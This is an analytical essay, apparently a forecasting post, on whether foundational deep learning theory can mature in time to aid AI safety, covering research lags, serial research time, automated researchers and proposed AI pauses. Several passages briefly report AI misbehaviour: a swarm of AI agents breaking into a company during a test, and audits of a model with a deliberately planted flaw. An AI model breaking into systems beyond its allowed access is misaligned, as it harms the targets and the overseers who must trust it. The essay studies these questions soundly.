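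μP took one year to become useful to engineers, and five years later it has no clear safety use. If μP also speeds up AI progress by reducing the compute needed for tuning, it leaves less time for safety research.

### Doubts about how useful the theory is

Sceptics in AI safety grant that some theory of training will probably emerge, but doubt that it will be useful. One complaint is that learning mechanics has mostly explained things people already knew. Another rule about the learning rate is an example. Engineers often process training examples in batches, and if they double both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps, training follows nearly the same path. This was a rule of thumb before theorists explained why it works by modelling training as a random process in continuous time.

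The explanation led to a new, testable recommendation, though again one about the efficiency of training. In 2022, theorists extended the explanation to optimisers like Adam and argued that their learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. If an engineer quadruples the batch size, the learning rate should double, whereas the older rule would have quadrupled it.

Another objection is that engineers could have found rules like μP without the theory, by measuring how the best learning rate changes with width or by using a toy model. The calculation above needs only simple arithmetic about how changes add up, whereas the full analysis takes a lot of difficult mathematics. This weakens the case for μP as a success of deep theory. However, a rule is usually easier to derive once somebody has found it, and the full analysis also showed that there were only two sensible outcomes,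 which a few experiments could not have shown.

The most important objection for safety is that learning mechanics is meant to predict averages over many parameters and examples, not to help an auditor find out whether a particular network has learned to deceive. Simon and colleagues largely agree that such a theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, so its safety value depends on interpretability.

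The date a theory is expected to mature is nearly always too early an estimate of when it will help safety, because people still have to put it into practice. If the theory matures in 2036, interpretability researchers take three years to turn it into better tools, and developers take another year to adopt them, safety benefits only in 2040. Some of these stages could overlap, and researchers could start applying partial results earlier, which would shorten the delay.

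Simpler ideas seem to have helped safety sooner. Amodei writes that, after 2021, Anthropic's researchers found that most units in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts, because a network can store more concepts than it has units. They call this superposition. It blocked progress until they and others borrowed the sparse autoencoder from signal processing and used it to find combinations of units that correspond to cleaner concepts. By April 2025, Anthropic had run an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

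About four years passed between the basic mathematics and a staged audit. The audit is much closer to a safety benefit than anything μP has produced, though the flaw was deliberate and the teams knew to look for one. Amodei said that knowing all the concepts and circuits in a model would still leave a gap between theory and practical value. This history suggests that researchers concerned about short timelines should prefer theory that applies directly to the tools people already use.

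### Timaeus's schedule and the results so far

Singular learning theory is a better test of these timescales, because its researchers aim to improve safety and wrote down when they hoped to do so. Timaeus, which works on the theory, started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and around $2.5 million for the year. It reported that experiments on small transformers had confirmed basic predictions of the theory, including that networks learn in distinct stages, some of which don't show up in the loss.

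Timaeus also reported that its main measurement now worked on models with billions of parameters. This measurement estimates λ, the theory's measure of complexity, by sampling parameter settings near those of the trained network and averaging how much the loss rises. Timaeus had worried that large models would need far too many samples, but found that a few hundred often gave consistent answers. It said this didn't establish whether the methods would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or whether they would improve safety.

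Ji, Wang and Sun, an outside group, have since raised a more basic doubt in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They found that the usual sampling settings move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions, so the draws are no longer near the trained network in any useful sense. If the draws are restrained enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflects only the restraint. Agreement among a few hundred draws therefore doesn't show that they measure the right thing.

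Ji and colleagues built a stricter version of the measurement and tested it on Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and 154 public snapshots from its training. They chose bracket matching, where the model must close nested brackets in the right order, because the correct method is known exactly. They disabled parts of the network to find which ones did the matching, then measured the geometry of all 144 components at every snapshot.

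When a component became more or less important to the task between snapshots, the curvature of the loss around its parameters tended to change too. The median correlation was 0.51 after controlling for other factors, but much of it came from a trend shared by the whole model. Other geometric measures did pick out individual components. These results are encouraging evidence that geometry carries information about mechanisms in a real language model. They are still far from being useful for safety, because the task is elementary and the finished model gets only 59.5% of the closing brackets right. The main correlation also comes from a standard measure of curvature, so it is not strong evidence that researchers need singular learning theory to find these patterns.

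Researchers in this line of work have also moved from reading networks to changing them. *Patterning* (2026) uses quantities called susceptibilities, which measure how a network's internal structure responds to a small change in its training data. To a first approximation,

change in structure = χ × change in data

where χ is a table of susceptibilities. To get a desired change in structure, researchers run the equation backwards and solve for the data. In a small language model, they gave some training text more weight and other text less, and could make a particular circuit form earlier or later. This was the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. It is a small version of the control over structure that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want.

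*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to reward models, which brings it closer to how companies align chatbots. A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, then scores a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models can pick up biases, such as favouring long answers whatever their quality. The method calculates how each training pair affects the unwanted tendency, then reweights the pairs for retraining. Timaeus had named better selection of this kind of training data as a payoff for 2027 or later, so a prototype in September 2026 is slightly early.

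Progress has been slower in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to that setting and tests it on an agent searching for cheese in a small world. During training, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible shrank in steps while the complexity of its solution rose in steps, as the theory would suggest. The paper still calls the theory's link to ordinary training conjectural and says that, for Bayesian learning, researchers have verified the theory only in small models.

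Timaeus seems to have missed its nearer-term targets. In early 2025 it planned to work on models with tens of billions of parameters that year, and possibly hundreds of billions. In November 2026, the largest applications Ji and colleagues list are to a language model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model with 9 billion. There may be work on larger models that they don't mention.

The group's own leaders provide more direct evidence. In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a nonprofit called Sequent, later renamed Resolution (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). In its founding statement, Resolution says that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet managed to affect how deep learning works at frontier scale, and calls doing so within two or three years an immense challenge. Founders of a large new organisation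 have a reason to describe smaller ones as inadequate, but these founders were partly describing their own work, so the admission is probably accurate. At least a year earlier, Timaeus had hoped to demonstrate improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months.

Resolution is still pursuing several approaches at once. It hopes that a better understanding of deep learning can improve the later stages of frontier training in the near term, and it is also working toward mathematical guarantees that would take longer. It says that all of its approaches could fail. Resolution has far more money than Timaeus had. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution also says there that much of the relevant theory now moves at academic speed, while AI developers have more resources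 and faster feedback. Old schedules could therefore be too long or too short, since a group with 60 times the budget may not repeat the pace of a group of eight.

### Reading a lag from past cases

The lag has varied widely in the cases so far. The step from theory to a working demonstration took a year for μP, and the step from the mathematics of language-model interpretability to a staged audit took about four. Watanabe set out singular learning theory in a 2009 book, and the standard way of estimating λ in neural networks appeared at a conference 16 years later, in 2025. Practitioners were already using the batch-size rule before the theory behind it was developed.

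Averaging these numbers would understate the typical lag, because people remember and write about the research that proved useful. Suppose ten lines of research began ten years ago, and three of them found a use, after two, four and six years. Their average lag is four years. But the other seven still have no use, so the median lag for all ten is more than ten years and might be infinite. A planner who used the four-year average would think that research started today had a good chance of finding a use by 2031. Counting all ten, the chance is about 20%, since only two found a use within five years.

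The dates in the table need the same correction. Amodei's 5 to 10 years is an estimate of how long success would take on the trajectory he saw in 2025, and he was betting strongly on success, not treating it as certain. A planner considering foundational science as a route to safety needs to know both the chance that it ever succeeds and how long it takes if it does. The invented 25% for 2035 could describe research that is certain to succeed eventually but probably after 2035, or research that will either succeed by 2035 or never. Speeding up the work helps meet a 2035 deadline only in the first case.

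## Research time that more people cannot replace

Extra people can speed up parallel research, which splits into pieces that many people can do at once, more than serial research, in which each step needs the result of the step before.

### Soares's model

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment theory, illustrated this distinction with a toy model in 2022. He supposed that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would work for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years.) The other 100 person-years form four pieces that different people can work on in parallel, but each piece takes at least 25 years of sequential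 work, however many people are available.

The whole project therefore has a minimum length:

time ≥ the larger of (total work ÷ number of people) and (longest serial piece)

With 40 people, both quantities are 25 years. Four people work on the serial pieces and 36 do everything else. Hiring another 40,000 people would not finish the work any sooner.

If AGI is 26 years away, those 40 people finish with a year to spare. Suppose a research programme completes all 900 parallel person-years immediately, but also makes AI more capable and brings AGI two years closer. AGI then arrives in 24 years, one year before the serial work is finished, even though the programme did 90% of the total work. Soares was answering researchers who defend work that advances AI capabilities by saying it advances alignment even more. He thinks they use up scarce serial time to get parallel work that was never the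 bottleneck.

Losing two years causes failure only because the deadline falls so close to the date when the serial work would be finished. If the deadline is uncertain, the trade can be worthwhile. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 15 to 35 years from now, losing two years cuts the chance of finishing the serial work in time from 50% to 40%. If the programme also raises the chance of finishing the parallel work from 50% to 80%, and the two chances are independent, the overall chance of success rises from 25% to 32%. These percentages are invented, and Soares would say that the parallel work is much more likely to succeed without help than this example assumes. The disagreement is then about which work is the bottleneck, which the example can't settle.

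### Why theory might be serial

Soares expects research to be easier to do in parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave. With good enough tools for looking inside an AI system, a very large number of people could study it at the same time. He expects research that depends on having the right concepts to be much more serial. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which each needed somebody to go away for years and rethink a subject.

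Soares also thinks technical fields often grow up around concepts that are subtly wrong. In the worst case, a field can't progress until a new generation of researchers arrives, who learn the flawed framework well enough to see what is confused about it and are young enough to invent another. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years is unlikely to be enough, however many people work on it. He considers even the 25 years in his model fast for this kind of work.

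The historical cases are mixed evidence that some research takes time no matter how many people work on it. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915, but very few others were working on the problem, so nobody knows how much sooner a hundred people would have solved it. Quantum mechanics better fits the idea that some advances need a new generation of researchers. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and 25 years later physicists in their twenties developed much of the new theory.

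Soares also claims that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He observes that a talented newcomer to alignment usually starts a new line of research and does little to speed up anyone else's. Assistants might roughly double a leading researcher's pace, but adding a second leading researcher doesn't.

Even when work divides easily, researchers may choose different problems instead of concentrating on the same one. A shared agenda or a persuasive manager might fix this, but neither would shorten a chain of dependent steps. Having researchers go in ten directions also makes it more likely that one of them is right, which is useful when nobody knows where the answer is.

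### Replies to the model

Critics pointed out that adding people speeds up plenty of technical work, citing engineering and the rapid technological progress of wartime. People sympathetic to Soares answered that engineers can divide up a problem once somebody has specified it. They argued that alignment researchers can't yet say what a solution would involve even in principle, so the serial stage comes first and large numbers of engineers are useful afterwards.

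A more important reply for short timelines is that alignment may not need a full theory. Developers might manage with techniques that work well enough on the next generation of AI systems, then use those systems to improve the techniques for the generation after. The techniques would have to stay ahead of capabilities in every generation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee and that using AI reliably for oversight remains an unsolved problem. This makes the approach look fragile, but it does not speed up the development of a theory.

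Other critics doubted that anyone can tell in advance which work is serial. To identify the longest chain of steps, a planner would need to know the route to the solution, and part of that knowledge comes from parallel research. Interpretability seems to contain both kinds of work. Finding a good way to interpret transformers may have been a serial step, while thousands of people could share the work of cataloguing what individual features do. This uncertainty is a good reason not to fund only the work that looks serial today, but the distinction still matters because, as Delaney pointed out, nobody can rush serial work at the end.

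The same reasoning applies to AI capabilities. If AGI depends on a long chain of new ideas, parallel work that helps both fields may hardly bring AGI closer, and the loss would be less than the two years in Soares's example. If companies can reach AGI mainly by scaling up current methods, his worry still applies.

### How serial is deep learning science?

Deep learning is unusually well suited to parallel experiments. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers know the exact equations that govern training and can record every weight, gradient and internal signal. Experiments are also fairly cheap, quick and easy to repeat. The ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list are separate enough for ten groups to start on them at once.

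Simon and colleagues say the difficulty is complexity, since nothing about the training process is hidden. Several of their problems amount to finding the right definition, so a shortage of measurements isn't the main obstacle. Researchers can compare what two networks have learned in many ways, such as checking whether the networks treat the same inputs as close neighbours, or joining the early layers of one to the later layers of the other and seeing whether the result still works. Nobody knows which of these methods a theory should use, and another thousand comparisons may not help until somebody has a better idea of what "similar" should mean. Defining a "feature" poses much the same problem.

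Some problems probably can't be solved until others are. Theorists would like to predict, before a model is trained, how steeply its loss will fall with more data or compute. Many researchers believe this slope depends largely on structure in the training data, and there is no good theory of that structure yet. Different groups could work on the two problems at the same time, but the group predicting the slope might be stuck until the group studying the data succeeded.

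The field has already changed its framework once. Earlier theorists asked what simple models could represent and when a model was guaranteed to generalise. Those guarantees did not explain why large networks work so well, so theorists turned to predicting typical behaviour and checking it by experiment. This resembles the pattern Soares describes, but new evidence seems to have mattered at least as much as new people. Simon and colleagues note that the similarity between different networks' representations became apparent only in the last few years, as models grew. More theorists could not have noticed it sooner, because the larger models did not yet exist.

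Deep learning science is probably less serial than the alignment theory Soares had in mind, since researchers can test a bad concept with little effort and drop it. Simon and colleagues expect faster progress now partly because the field has grown and drawn researchers from physics, mathematics and neuroscience. But nobody has measured the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, and a few difficult definitions could take years more after the rest of the work is finished.

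### What automated researchers change

Chan and colleagues write that once AI systems match experts at AI research, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if running costs are similar to today's. Leading companies currently employ thousands. How much faster research would go depends on how well the AI copies can work in parallel.

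Economists often assume that

rate of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

where λ is at most 1. A lower λ means that researchers duplicate more of each other's work or find it harder to coordinate, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the stepping-on-toes effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 for technology as a whole, so 100 times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast. Forecasters discussing AI research have suggested values nearer 0.4 or 0.55, which would give a speed-up of about 6 or 13.

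All of these values imply that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, whereas in Soares's model researchers beyond the fortieth make no difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests an intermediate possibility, in which a growing population of AI researchers does the most easily divided tasks first, so each further addition helps less.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there is a limit to how much research effort people can use at any one time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Better tools can raise the limit. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for example, engineers could test many changes at once. A limit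 that can change seems more realistic than a fixed 25 years, but Trammell says researchers have barely studied where it is. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find out when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. The experiment would also directly test whether the work of automated researchers adds up.

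Copies of one AI system should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share code and experimental records. But they share the same biases too, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Shared biases are a particular problem for finding new concepts. If the current ideas about features are subtly wrong, a million copies trained on the existing literature could all inherit the mistake. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. If they can, they could also produce a "new generation" of researchers without the wait for people to grow up.

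Faster thinking shortens a chain of dependent thoughts, but extra copies don't. As an invented example, suppose a theory needs 9 years of parallel work at today's staffing, 4 years of sequential conceptual work and 2 years of experiments that nobody can speed up. Suppose also that these stages don't overlap and that the parallel work divides perfectly.

| Researchers | Parallel work | Conceptual work | Experiments | Total |
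|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 9 years | 4 years | 2 years | 15 years |
| 100 times as many | 0.09 | 4 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Same number, thinking 10 times as fast | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 100 times as many, thinking 10 times as fast | 0.009 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |

For research that adding people cannot speed up, making AI researchers ten times faster helps more than running a hundred times as many. Developers may be able to gain some speed by running fewer copies faster on the same computing power.

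Better judgement can also shorten the chain, because a researcher who avoids a dead end saves the time it would have taken. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on experimental research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Better taste yields more progress from the same experimental compute. The paper estimates that this benefit, expressed as a multiplier on compute, doubles with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Choosing good experiments is easier to measure than inventing a good concept, so this result is only modest evidence that AI systems will find the concepts deep learning science lacks.

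The remaining constraint is experiments that take a fixed time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far such processes limit progress. For deep learning science, the limit is mild when small networks are enough, but serious when a theory needs testing on the largest models, because researchers can't work out what the end of a training run looks like before the run gets there. More efficient training would help, and many researchers can study saved snapshots of a single run, as Ji and colleagues did with Pythia-1B.

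Ord shows how much a fixed delay can slow research done in rounds. He describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and then think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This can't happen if each round has a minimum length. With three months of unavoidable testing added to every round, the first ten rounds take about 6.5 years instead of 4, and in the tenth the researchers think for less than two days and then wait three months. Fixed delays would also limit a theory that develops through repeated rounds of thinking and testing.

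Such delays would also slow AI developers down, which could leave more calendar time for theory. But Ord thinks AI that improves AI would probably accelerate capabilities more than safety research. On the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, provided no other bottleneck appears. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If a theorist started a three-month experiment then, AI would advance by more than two years' worth of today's progress before the result came in, unless AI development had been paused.

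## Whether a pause would let the science mature

A pause in AI development would give slow research more calendar time, which hiring cannot do. Applied to foundational deep learning science, the argument for a pause has four premises:

1. A pause moves the deadline later.
2. Researchers keep working on the science during the pause.
3. The science matures within the time gained.
4. Developers then use it to build the decisive systems.

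If AI developers stop for *d* years while researchers work at their usual speed, the deadline comes *d* years later but the science matures on the same date. By the marginal formula, this helps as much as making the science mature *d* years sooner. Suppose again that the science would mature in 2040 and that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 2030 to 2050. Without a pause, the science has a 50% chance of being ready in time. A two-year pause raises that chance to 60%, because the science is then ready if the deadline would otherwise have fallen any time after 2038.

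A pause can also help a planner with short timelines if it is uncertain when the science will mature. Suppose the science is equally likely to mature at any time from 2030 to 2050, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 2027 to 2035. A two-year pause then raises the chance that the science matures before the deadline from about 8% to 15%. But a short pause helps only if the work was nearly finished. In Soares's model, where the serial work takes 25 years, two extra years change the outcome only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 23 and 25 years after the work began. If AGI would have arrived after five years, the pause still leaves 18 years of work undone.

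Researchers might also slow down during a pause, and developers might make up some of the delay afterwards. If the science proceeds at a fraction *r* of its usual speed and developers later recover a fraction *c* of the lost time, then

net time gained = *d* × (*r* − *c*)

With *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, a two-year pause gives the science about seven more months, which adds 3 points in the 2040 example instead of 10. If *c* is larger than *r*, the pause leaves the science worse off than no pause.

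### Halts, slower progress and single-company pauses

In a full halt, every developer stops training more capable models. If everyone complied and nobody made up the lost time afterwards, the deadline for the science to mature would be later by the length of the halt.

If developers work at half speed for four years, they delay the deadline by two years, as a two-year halt would. Researchers have more to study during the slowdown than during a halt, because new models keep appearing.

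When one company pauses its training, its rivals can keep working toward the decisive systems. A company that is six months ahead can therefore delay those systems by about six months at most, even if it stops for two years. Postponing a single training run delays them even less, because the company's staff can spend the time improving the next one.

### What companies have proposed and done

In 2023, an open letter called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign it (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, 2026). In April 2025, Amodei still wrote that nobody could stop AI progress, though people could steer it and change the order in which developers build things.

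By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI development, though not halt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment. Anthropic immediately committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, but *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026) points out that this lets outsiders check Anthropic's work and does not slow it. A slowdown would depend on agreements among companies in democratic countries, and eventually with China.

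In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed a more cautious request, called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

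Neither document gives much reason to think that a pause would be used for foundational science. The July statement, which Clark reprints in *Import AI 467*, lists addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight as uses for the time, and does not mention basic science. Amodei's uses, as The Indian Express summarises them in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, are operational excellence, alignment, interpretability and testing. He writes that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, which is a reason to want a theory of training. Interpretability is the closest item on his list to such a theory, but a company could follow the whole list without funding any learning mechanics.

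The pauses companies have made were short and had urgent purposes. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. In August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, though in February it had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

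According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects it to bring great benefits, and believes that people can build it safely. He promised to stop if he came to believe otherwise. His main new proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version. His five principles for legislation do not include a research programme. Companies have continued to release models, including OpenAI's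 Astra 6.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

### How much time these measures would gain

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the delays. The last column below shows how much each delay would raise the chance that the science is ready by the deadline, using the earlier invented forecasts that the science matures in 2040 and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 2030 to 2050.

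| Measure | Median delay | Added chance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late while other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Under 0.05 points |
| 14-day wait for each new frontier model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 0.2–0.4 points |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones | 0.8–2.1 points |
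| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 5–10 points |

The estimates assume that companies keep observing the waiting periods as AI accelerates, and Lifland describes the 60–90-day case as generous because it applies the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He argues that even if six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and no progress occurs during the waits, the waits would gain only 84 days. Lifland's figures are probably lower because companies can carry on with their older models.

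The last column probably makes the shorter measures look more useful than they are. Lifland expects the milestones these measures delay to arrive within a few years, and moving a deadline from early to late 2028 wouldn't help if the theory matures in 2040. Even two extra years would only move a 2028 deadline to 2030, the earliest date in Amodei's range for a reliable interpretability checkup. The extra time could still let researchers finish a partial result, such as a better definition of a feature.

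Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He does not believe people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the safety research. Amodei claims only that a year or two of slowdown would greatly reduce the risk. On either view, foundational science would gain much more from a delay of years than from any proposed waiting period.

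### Catching up after a halt

In her well-known essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), interpretability researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would leave safety researchers with only weaker models to test their ideas on, make later progress more abrupt, and push AI development underground or into countries with laxer rules.

The worry about abrupt progress comes largely from stored-up computing power. Chip factories would keep running during a halt on training, so developers could suddenly train much larger models once it ended. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 4–5 times a year, while better algorithms made that power three times as effective each year. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about 58% of the combined growth. By a rough calculation, developers could recover up to 58% of the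 time lost to a two-year halt if it stopped work on algorithms but companies kept buying chips at the old rate. The science would then gain about ten months.

The true figure might well be lower, because a company that can't train bigger models has less reason to buy the chips. Governments could also restrict computing power directly, and Lifland favours caps on how much of it companies can use for AI research. If the largest training runs stayed at today's size and algorithms improved as fast as before, AI would progress at about 42% of its old speed. Five years of progress would then take about twelve, and the seven extra years would help a slowly developing theory far more than a two-year halt would. These numbers are only an illustration, since companies might work harder on algorithms if they couldn't buy more computing power, or find fewer improvements without big experiments to test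 them on.

If developers catch up quickly after a pause, this hurts theory done on small models as much as any other research, because it changes only the deadline. Some of the theory could even make the catch-up faster. If theorists spent the pause finding more rules like μP, developers would have better training recipes when it ended.

### Having only existing models to study

Belrose thought that alignment research needs feedback from real systems and that it had gone badly when researchers had no capable models to experiment on. *The Checklist*, an older plan for safety work at Anthropic, similarly makes staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority for its first phase, because safety work depends on access to the best technology.

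Amodei agrees that the objection was right in 2023. He compares studying the alignment risks of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks today's models could provide almost endless insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. That seems like a good answer for a pause of a year or two, because researchers have barely begun to explain the models they already have and are unlikely to run out of things to study.

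This objection is weakest against theory done on small models. Researchers can study why the sharpest curvature rises to about 2/η without a new frontier model, and saved snapshots of older models are enough for work like that of Ji and colleagues. A full halt could still keep researchers from discovering some phenomena, because the next finding like the similarity between networks' representations may require larger models than anyone has trained. Slowing development instead of halting it would reduce this problem.

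A halt would also give theorists time to catch up, a benefit that Belrose's argument leaves out. When developers change their methods every few months, a theory can be out of date before it is finished. If the methods stayed the same for a few years, researchers would have a better chance of explaining the systems that developers build next.

### Rivals who keep going

Without China, the length of a pause is limited by how far ahead the pausing countries are. Lifland says the US lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks are necessary, so he thinks an international agreement is probably essential. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would push the frontier much further on its own. If he is right, a moderate American slowdown would be less risky, but neither view supports pausing for a decade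 of theoretical work without China.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an article in The New Indian Express, describes a model of such a race from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players and four inputs: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up. That outcome ends when the player behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but reducing its supply of chips doesn't end it. This result is a reason to doubt Amodei's emphasis on export controls. It also suggests an indirect use for foundational science, since a convincing theory of why a training method is dangerous might persuade a rival to stop.

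An agreement would also need a way to check compliance. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI improving itself to the SALT treaties, which capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert goes further, arguing in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

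OpenAI has proposed one measure, the perplexity of its models after pretraining. Perplexity describes how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so it falls as the test loss falls. Theorists who study scaling laws could help, because they already try to predict that loss. But the measure would not reflect improvements from later training, and two models with the same perplexity can have different dangerous skills.

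Some people want a company to stop even if nobody joins it. Häggström supports this position, called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which the blogger Scott Alexander opposed in November. Stopping alone would give the science only as much extra time as the company's lead over its rivals, so the case for it depends on whether others follow its example. Lifland's preferred plan has a similar aim. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

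Amodei would rather widen the American lead over the next three to five years to leave more room for negotiating limits later. For a theory that matures in the late 2030s, limits that begin in 2030 could be as good as limits that begin now, but they would come too late if the deadline falls before 2030.

### What researchers would do with the time

A pause helps the science only if people spend it on the science, and the pauses of 2026 suggest that companies would have more urgent work. After a security breach, safety staff need to contain the models, repair the training environments and improve monitoring. According to Infobae, Amodei attributed Anthropic's incidents partly to "imperfect filtering" of broken training environments, and a company can fix its filtering without understanding why networks generalise.

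Such demands would lower *r* most for researchers inside the AI companies. Much of the theory in this field comes from universities and nonprofits such as Timaeus and Resolution, whose staff would not have to stop their research to handle an emergency at OpenAI. Their work on small models also needs less of the companies' computing power. These groups could still lose people to better-paid security jobs, or funding to projects with faster results.

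A long halt might have the opposite effect. Companies would have many skilled researchers who could no longer train larger models, and some could move to theory. If this raised the speed of the science by half, so that *r* was 1.5, a two-year halt would produce three years' worth of progress. Soares's distinction applies here, because the new arrivals would speed up experiments more than the search for the right concepts. They might also spend the halt inventing better algorithms, which would raise *c*.

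### Pauses that end when the science is ready

A pause with a fixed end date expires whether or not the science has matured. Developers would then be eager to make up for lost time and could easily ignore an unfamiliar theory that slowed them down. They would therefore be least likely to use the science just after a short pause, unless regulators or customers required it.

A conditional pause would last until developers could show that they know how to build the next systems safely. Lifland's overall goal is of this kind, since he wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to make it safe. Under such a rule, if it held, the deadline would wait for whatever science the safety case needed. Faster research would then be valuable because it shortened the pause and made it less likely to collapse. If a pause has a 10% chance of collapsing each year,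 it has a 35% chance of lasting ten years and a 39% chance of lasting nine. (The 10% is invented.)

Even an unlikely long pause matters to a planner with short timelines. The short-timeline planner in the earlier worked example put a 60% chance on a deadline at the end of 2027. If this planner sees a one-in-six chance that an international agreement would move that deadline to 2035, ten percentage points of probability shift from 2027, when the science has a 1% chance of being ready, to 2035, when it has a 25% chance. The overall chance that the science is ready in time rises from 14.1% to 16.5%, if the science continues at its usual pace.

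A conditional pause also needs a test for when to end it, and nobody has a good one. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei promises to stop if safe AI proves impossible but doesn't explain how he would find out. Passing today's evaluations would be too weak a test. A theory that predicted how a model would generalise could provide a better one. Until researchers have such a theory, governments would have to decide when to end the pause using the same weak evidence that prompted it.

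## The case for setting slow research aside, and the replies

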